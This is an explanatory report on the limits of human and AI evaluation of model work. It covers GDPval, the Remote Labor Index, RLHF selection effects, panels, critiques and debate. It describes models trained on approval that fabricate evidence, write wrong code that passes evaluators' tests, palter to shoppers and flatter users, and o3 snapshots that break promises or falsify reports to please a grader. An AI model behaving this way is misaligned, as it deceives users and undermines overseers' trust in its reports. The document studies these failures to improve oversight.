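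### Formatting and file types

Grading in GDPval was only partly blind, because a model's stylistic habits could identify it. Graders' verdicts also depended a good deal on presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and at calculations, and lost mainly because of its formatting, with stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs.

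The researchers then gave GPT-5 about a page of extra instructions to turn its files into images, look at them and fix what was wrong. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points, more than twice the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since the instructions also told the model to check its work for mistakes.

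Graders were right to mark down a PDF full of black squares, which no client would want. But we can't tell from a five-point rise in win rate alone whether the arithmetic improved or only the layout.

### How serious the losses were

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. In about half, they considered its work usable but weaker than the human's. In 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work. In about 26%, they rated its work bad and unfit for use, and in about 3% they rated it catastrophic, a category for work that insulted a customer, gave the wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

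GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. The 3% of losses that contained dangerous mistakes therefore made up at most about 1.8% of all its work. That figure leaves out any dangerous mistakes in the work that won, because the experts re-examined only the losses.

A model can win expert comparisons far more often without making fewer of these mistakes. Suppose a company has two models prepare 1,000 payroll spreadsheets each. A cosmetic flaw costs $20 to fix, and a spreadsheet that causes the company to pay the wrong people costs $50,000.

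| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the accountant's | 400 | 850 |
| Worse because of a cosmetic flaw | 580 | 130 |
| Worse because it pays the wrong people | 20 | 20 |
| Win rate, counting ties | 40% | 85% |
| Cost of errors | $1,011,600 | $1,002,600 |

The win rate more than doubles, but the cost of errors falls by less than 1%. This assumes that graders notice every wrong payment. If they miss some, the spreadsheets containing those errors may count as wins.

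Asking graders about severity every time would help, but 220 tasks are too few to track rare errors. If 2% of a model's work contained a catastrophic mistake, one attempt at each task would produce about four such mistakes. A new model with half that rate would produce about two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. To detect the improvement reliably, OpenAI would need more than 2,000 pieces of work from each model.

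The time that AI saves also depends on someone checking for such errors. On average, professionals needed 404 minutes to do a GDPval task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional would review the attempt and redo the task if it fell short. The model itself takes only minutes, so with win rate w the expected time is roughly:

109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

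At GPT-5's 39%, this comes to nearly six hours, only slightly faster than working without AI. At 85% it is under three hours, and review takes up almost two thirds of that. A busy office could then save most of the remaining time by skipping the review, the step that might catch the wrong payroll. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate doesn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### Work that a client would accept

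Another benchmark from late 2025 gave a much lower estimate of what AI could do. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as an animated advertisement and a bathroom redesign. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as meeting the brief at least as well. At launch, the best AI agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

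The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026) gave a figure of 16.1% that month in *Import AI 464*. Some of the rise comes from a higher spending limit, which went from $30 per project at launch to $150 for Fable 5, and from a second AI that now criticises the work before delivery.

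Three OpenAI models have scores on both benchmarks. The comparison is approximate because the settings varied and GPT-5's GDPval figure, by the paper's definition, counts only outright wins.

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores grew from 37 percentage points for GPT-5 to 79 for GPT-5.5. In relative terms it narrowed, since GPT-5's GDPval score was 23 times its Remote Labor Index score and GPT-5.5's was 14 times. Fable 5's result suggests that Remote Labor Index scores have started to catch up, but OpenAI's later announcements give no GDPval win rate for Fable 5 to compare it with.

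The wording of the question probably explains little of the gap, since evaluators in both cases compare the AI's work with a professional's and count an equally good piece as a success. The tasks differ more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video, audio or architectural drawings. Early agents often produced amateurish work, and Scale Labs found that 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early.

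Project length doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Models' GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index models did at least as well on long projects as on short ones, so METR's time horizon would describe these results poorly. The freelance projects aren't especially open-ended either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both benchmarks use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

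Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but almost every early project on the Index failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the 94.4% rate is weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on nearly acceptable work.

In one of GPT-5.5's bathroom projects, the client wanted realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive one, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this.

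The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge that could open the files, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center thinks the judge failed because checking such work takes the same skill with professional software that the models lack. If OpenAI used an automatic grader for its 2026 GDPval scores, those scores could be too high for a similar reason, even if they rank the models correctly.

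### When models usually beat the human reference

A win rate becomes less useful well before it reaches 100%. At 85%, the losses are equivalent to 33 of the 220 tasks. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they reversed nearly a quarter of them, so some of GPT-5.5's losses may also reflect a grader's mistake or taste. A better model would have few real losses left to turn into wins.

The 71% agreement that OpenAI measured among its experts in 2025 also stops being informative. Two graders who each favoured the model at random 85% of the time would agree more often than that, on about 75% of comparisons. OpenAI would need to measure agreement again on the work of current models to show that its graders can still tell better work from worse.

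Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated the ceiling and suggested replacing the human reference with increasingly strong models. OpenAI's announcements have since moved in that direction. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI dropped the win rate against professionals and listed GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis that gives each model a chess-style Elo rating. Fable 5 had 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would beat Sol only 52% of the time, but Sol would beat GPT-5.5 81% of the time. These ratings leave room to measure further progress, although OpenAI did not say in that announcement how the comparisons were judged.

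Such a rating no longer shows whether the work is good enough to use. If two models leave the same step out of the golf-club PDF, neither loses points to the other, while comparison with a concierge's version would have exposed the omission. The Remote Labor Index also has an Elo rating, but it keeps the human reference by fixing the freelancers' score at 1,000. A GDPval rating could do the same if experts still compared some of the models' work with professionals'.

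OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave no GDPval score. Its measures of professional work included Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a benchmark of long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, so a model can succeed without beating a person. The best model passed 45.9% of the benchmark's 122 public tasks. This kind of test works only if someone can define success in advance. A checker could confirm that the golf-club PDF includes every booking step, but a person would still have to judge whether a new concierge would find the document easy to follow.

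## Training a model on human approval: what is improved and what is lost

The studies discussed so far asked what evaluators thought of finished work. In training, evaluators' judgments also change the work a model goes on to produce. Evaluators approve of correct answers and of well-presented ones, so training on their approval could improve either correctness or presentation. How much each improves depends on how widely the model's answers vary in that respect and on which differences evaluators can see.

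### Quality, ratings and learned reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities. True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Experts with no time limit can often determine it, but they cost too much to check every answer used in training. The human rating is one person's judgment, usually made in a hurry. The learned reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and is the quantity that training directly increases.

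In the lease example, only true quality depends on what the lease says. A hurried reader may not check the lease, and the reward model may never be given it.

If training raises the learned reward but not the human rating, people can usually see that something has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure although its summaries were barely readable. But if training raises both the reward and the rating without making the answers better, even a developer who spot-checks the answers may approve of them.

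### Keeping the best of 16 answers

A small calculation shows how approval can select for presentation. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, and a person rates each one as follows:

rating = quality + polish

Polish is everything that pleases the reader without making the answer better, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. Assume that quality and polish each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent, so a polished answer is no more or less likely to be right. Assume also that the person's rating is exactly the sum of the two. The developer keeps the highest-rated answer.

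The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The gain in rating divides between quality and polish in proportion to their variances. Writing σ_q and σ_p for their standard deviations:

gain in quality = 1.77 × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_p²)

gain in polish = 1.77 × σ_p² / √(σ_q² + σ_p²)

| Spread of quality (σ_q) | Spread of polish (σ_p) | Gain in quality | Gain in polish |
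|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.73 |

When quality varies little, almost all the gain is in polish. The chosen answer's rating still rises by 1.80, compared with 2.50 when the spreads are equal, so a developer who watches only the ratings sees a substantial improvement. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 hardly improves quality. With 1,000 answers, polish rises by about 3.2 and quality by about 0.13.

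The spread of quality could shrink because a model has become so good that nearly all its answers to a question are at an expert's level. That case is fairly harmless, since even a perfect judge could have gained only 0.35 by choosing the best of the 16. But if quality still has a spread of 1 and the evaluator notices only a fifth of each difference, the developer discards much better answers than the ones it keeps, and quality rises by 0.35 when a perfect judge would have gained 1.77.

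The assumption most likely to fail is that polish and quality are independent. They may rise together, for instance because a model explains a topic more clearly when it has the facts right, and then selecting for polish also improves quality. More polish may instead mean lower quality, as when an answer sounds more confident because it leaves out a necessary warning. With a spread of 0.2 for quality and 1 for polish, selection lowers quality once the correlation between them drops below −0.2. At −0.3, the chosen answer is about 0.04 worse than average.

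RLHF also optimizes more strongly than picking one answer from 16, because it repeats the selection many times. It can therefore produce answers that the original model would almost never have written, including some that the reward model scores very inaccurately because its training data contained nothing similar.

### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks for which they could check whether the model's work was correct. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answers. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct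 if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

The models were small, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. The researchers trained the question model in two ways, once with a reward model that learned from people's judgments of similar answers and once with a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. Because they had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, they watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule matched evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the evaluators matched each other (0.63).

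Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues had screened out careless applicants in a practice round and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

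| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

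Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the rise.

The evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the result doesn't depend on a few evaluators who were easily misled.

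As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize as wrong. One began by defending answer A and ended by supporting B. After training, its arguments consistently supported one answer, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In a question about paying for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also quoted real sentences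 that seemed to support a wrong answer, and evaluators who checked those quotations would have found them in the passage.

Training changed the programs in a similar way. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the fault in the first program, but the second passed all the tests they wrote and misled them.

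The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied instead on a few simple tests, the kind the training had rewarded the model for passing.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect such answers with a probe, a small program that looks for signs of a fault in a model's internal activity. Similar probes had been nearly perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but this probe did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

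### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes much of this. When Chandna and colleagues ran the experiment's published code on the question task, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly during training, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model published by the original researchers already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

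The explanation is probably that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve only the argument.

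The original paper mentions neither limit and describes the training as standard. This matters because its main claim was that ordinary RLHF leads to misleading answers even when no one designs it to.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. As reward rose, accuracy now rose too, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

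Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they did another run with the new model and instructions but the old shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but this run doesn't fit that explanation well, because accuracy stopped falling even though the text was still missing. The run isn't especially reassuring either, because the model may still have been learning to argue more persuasively, and nobody showed its answers to people.

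They found that the programming code allowed only 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the solution, which cut off about a third of the problems. They suspect that the limit on solutions encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model, repeat the human study or test the other reward model for questions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the supervision to be flawed. A person with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that can't see the article imitates a real weakness. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

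The reply is reasonable about the reward model but less convincing about the model in training, since a developer has no reason to ask thousands of questions after removing the answers. The comparison with hurried people is also incomplete. In the earlier research Wen and colleagues drew on, judges couldn't read the whole story but had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

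### What survives the dispute

The evaluators' ratings are still valid for the models they judged. People accepted far more wrong answers after the models were trained, even with the passage in front of them, though at an ordinary reading speed they could have read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. The explanation of how the answers persuaded them doesn't depend on whether the training was typical.

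The question task is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. With full information, at least one version of the training made the model more accurate, probably because being right now earned reward more easily than bluffing. The programming result is stronger evidence, because most of the problems were complete and the reward depended on running the code. A length limit might explain why programs were dense, but it less obviously explains why wrong programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Still, nobody has rerun that task without the limits.

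Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that one should first check whether the person or program doing the scoring has the information needed to recognise a right answer. Outside the laboratory, evaluators often lack this information. They may have to rate a summary of a report without reading the report, or an agent's account of its work without opening the files.

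### Shoppers who were happier and worse informed

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied language models acting as shop assistants. The customer could see only prices, while the assistant had information about some or all of the products' features. The researchers trained Llama models to maximise the customer's immediate satisfaction.

They then tested what the assistant told customers about the cheapest of three products. The product had the feature the customer wanted in a third of the 3,600 cases and lacked it in another third. In the remaining third, the assistant had no information about whether the product had it. The table shows how often one of the models claimed the product had the feature.

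| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues give as a 48% increase. But the assistant's "yes" had become almost uninformative. The three cases were equally common, so a "yes" was well founded about 73% of the time before training (87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8)) and 39% afterwards, not much better than the one in three that a customer could assume without asking.

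Training doesn't seem to have confused the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it separately, in multiple-choice form, how likely each statement was to be true, and compared this with what it told customers. They summarised the comparison in an index:

index = 1 − |r|

The score depends on r, the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement and whether the model asserts that statement. A model that asserts only what it rates as likely scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims still depend on what it rates as likely. A score near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with those probabilities, which resembles the indifference to truth that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Training on human approval raised the score by 0.285.

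The most damaging habit was paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. Paltering became more common after training, and each instance was linked to a larger loss for the customer. Its estimated effect on how well the purchase turned out went from −0.49 to −0.89.

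These results show what can happen when a model is trained only for satisfaction, whereas commercial developers also use other signals. The models were also small. On a broader set of 2,400 requests to 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points each. A language model labelled the text, and people who labelled the same kinds of text hardly agreed with each other. The findings on claims about product features are firmer because the researchers could check those claims against a list of the actual features.

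### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A less controlled case comes from ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

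The update introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery under control. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

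OpenAI then tested the combined update. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

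This isn't a clean test of training on users' ratings, because OpenAI changed the model's use of memory and recent data at the same time and did not publish how much each change contributed. It also described its explanation as an early assessment. The failure of the user test is clearer, because users' approval was part of both the training and the evidence for release, so a shared liking for flattery would have improved the result both times.

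Human judgment also helped expose the fault. Expert testers had sensed it before the release. After the release, two days of monitoring, including feedback from a much larger group of users, showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI then added tests for flattery and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good.

### Models that follow the grader

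A model can learn to flatter without any internal representation of who is rating it, because flattering answers earn more reward and so become more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether some models go further and adjust their behaviour to what they have learned about the grader, the program that scores their work.

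This is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because following either one leads to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then does what the grader in its documents rewards, the grader influences the model more than the leadership does.

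*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies its method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its programming task. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
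|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave a similar result. Tests of trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, also gave similar results on average, though the trend was weaker on some kinds of task. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, without a grader, the results changed much less over the training run.

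In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a striking example, a user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number. The request also contained stray text indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This study used automatic graders, so it is only indirect evidence about training on human ratings. It covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. But it suggests a second reason to be careful with good ratings. A model that follows the grader may be honest in a test because it has learned that graders reward honesty, and the test can't show what the model would do if it had learned something else.

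### A few known answers

Developers can avoid the cost of human ratings by letting a model judge the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solve school mathematics problems and then judge its own solutions. They asked it "Is the answer correct?" after each solution, and the reward depended on the probability it gave to "Yes". The training did not use an answer key.

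At first, this training raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as rewarding correct answers directly did. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued it for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had turned into stock phrases that repeated the final answer or declared it the only logical conclusion, and the model acting as judge tended to agree with such assertions.

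The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four different judge models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the trained model learned to produce empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Human panels have the same weakness when their members share a preference for confident answers.

A small number of known answers did help. When the researchers gave the judge the correct answer to 10% of the problems before its verdict, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With answers to only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

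It may seem surprising that 1% is enough. Rentschler and Roberts think that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also have helped, because it was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which becomes very negative as that probability approaches zero. Suppose a sound solution gets a "Yes" with probability 95%, and a wrong but assertive one gets 99% when the judge doesn't know the answer and 0.01% when it does. Over 100 problems, one of them with a known answer, the assertive style gains and loses the following amounts:

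gain on 99 unchecked problems = 99 × ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 4.1

loss on one checked problem = ln(0.95 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.2

The loss is more than twice the gain, so bluffing lowers the total reward. If the reward were the plain probability, the gain would be about 4.0 and the loss only 0.95, and the developer would need known answers for about 4% of the problems to remove the incentive to bluff. Human ratings usually have a fixed lowest score, so they resemble the plain probability more than the logarithm. A developer who uses human ratings may therefore need known answers for more than 1% of the problems, or a heavier penalty for the errors those answers expose.

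The experiment used one small model, problems with a single numerical answer, and models rather than people as judges. An expert could supply the known answer to a question about a lease or a drug interaction, at some expense, but nobody could supply one for a poem.

The judge saw the known answers, but the model writing the solutions did not. This was also important, because the model could not tell which problems had a reliable check. If a developer had known answers only for arithmetic, a model could learn to be accurate in arithmetic and persuasive in other subjects.

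## Ways to make human judgments more informative

A few tasks with known answers can keep training from rewarding bluffing, but for most work a developer still has to rely on human judgments. The developer can try to make those judgments more informative by asking more people, asking narrower questions, or having another AI assist or replace the judges. It can also test the judges on work whose flaws it already knows.

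### More judges

On a panel, several people read the same work and vote separately, and the majority decides. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when this helps. If n judges (an odd number) are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

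Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges from the panel.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

When evaluators are right less than half the time, a panel's majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about the output of the trained model. If 25 such evaluators judged independently, their majority would be right only about one time in five.

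An average above 50% doesn't rule this out, because some questions mislead most judges. Adding judges reduces random error but makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages to 60%. A panel of 25 is then almost always right on the easier questions but right only about 2% of the time on the misleading ones, where the developer would do better to ask one person. Overall, the panel is right 67% of the time, well short of 85%.

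*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a small panel adds. Each judge read a debate between two AI models about a scientific claim, a method discussed below. Individually, the judges were right about 61% of the time. When the researchers grouped their answers, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. A majority vote of three independent judges with 61% accuracy would be right about 67% of the time, but there were too few groups to tell whether the real panels fell short of that. Some of the judges also discussed the claim in small groups, which hardly changed their accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

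Dropping the unsure judges helped more. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75%, but kept little more than a quarter of the judgments. Filtering by confidence won't always work, since the more confident readers of ChatGPT's poems were wrong slightly more often about who wrote them.

### Smaller questions

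A judge comparing two answers about a lease may choose the better one by its tone. The developer could instead use written criteria, as HealthBench does for medical answers, and ask whether the answer counts two full months and whether it starts counting from the first of the following month.

Judges seem to agree more when a narrow question asks about a definite fact. OpenAI's contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about which critique was better. Narrow questions help less when the criterion itself calls for judgment, and HealthBench's physicians still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. It is less clear whether narrow questions improve accuracy, because neither study had the same judges assess the same work with and without criteria and then compared both sets of verdicts with an independent check.

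Splitting a broad question like "Is this paper good?" into narrower ones may still leave several that are matters of opinion. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten criteria from journal and conference reviewing guidelines by whether anyone could establish the right answer at the time of the review. They think a reviewer can do this fairly reliably for only one criterion, which is whether the paper reports everything it should. For five others, including technical soundness and reproducibility, they think a reviewer can find part of the evidence. For novelty, importance, clarity and fit with the journal, they think no reliable answer exists yet. Their sorting is debatable, since a journal could test a paper's clarity by asking readers questions about it.

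Checking every claim also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and the developer rejects any answer with a flagged claim. An answer with two true claims would be rejected about 10% of the time, and one with ten true claims about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Training on those rejections would teach the model to make fewer claims. Having another person check each flagged claim before it counts would remove most of this penalty but would take more work.

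Someone still has to combine the separate verdicts into a decision, and judges may weigh the same faults differently. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a reviewer's written comments on a conference paper, without the reviewer's score, and asked what score would fit them. ChatGPT chose 6 out of 10, but the reviewer had given 3. ChatGPT may have misread the comments, or the reviewer may have scored the paper more harshly than the comments justified. Readers can see this disagreement and look into it only because the reviewer wrote comments as well as a score.

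Judges with little time also need to choose what to check. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests mostly started grading the tests themselves. They later decided this was inefficient and preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and look there, for example at tests where a few missing points would make a student fail. That this worked better was their own opinion, and the method depends on knowing the AI's weaknesses, which may change with a new version.

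### AI critiques

An AI critique gives the judge a list of alleged faults alongside the work, and the judge decides which are real. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for language models in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. CriticGPT later extended the method to code, using the invented bugs described earlier.

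In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers looked for defects in AI-generated video ads, such as a product that looked wrong. For 60 of the ads, the researchers compared reviews made with an AI's findings on screen to reviews made with them hidden. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without.

The extra time doesn't seem to explain the extra defects. Even in reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers without the findings marked the product as wrong in only 35% of scenes. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked it wrong in 65% of scenes from the same ads. But a reviewer who accepts whatever the AI flags will also mark more scenes, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the additional defects were real. The 65% is also based on majority verdicts, while the 35% is an average of single reviews.

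Help from a model can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers by GPT-4 and checked the claims online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research the claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and after their research both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who search for a claim they have just read will often find something that appears to support it.

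Wang and colleagues give a small example of how a critique can replace the judge's own reading. They chose a paper that ICLR, an AI conference, had rejected after its four reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper that gave no score. Four new people, two of whom never opened the paper, read the critique and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from five points to one, which would look like an improvement to anyone measuring agreement. But all four had read the same list of strengths and weaknesses, so their scores may be little more than one opinion counted four times. The study had only one paper, four people and no known right score, so it can't establish how common this is.

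A developer could ask judges to record a verdict before and after they read the critique, which would show how much the critique changed their judgment. The developer could also add false complaints to some critiques and count how many the judges accept.

### Debate

A single critic may be wrong, and the judge may not notice. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In the lease example, one model would argue for 10 May. The other would quote the clause that starts the notice period on the first of the following month, and the judge would only have to read that clause.

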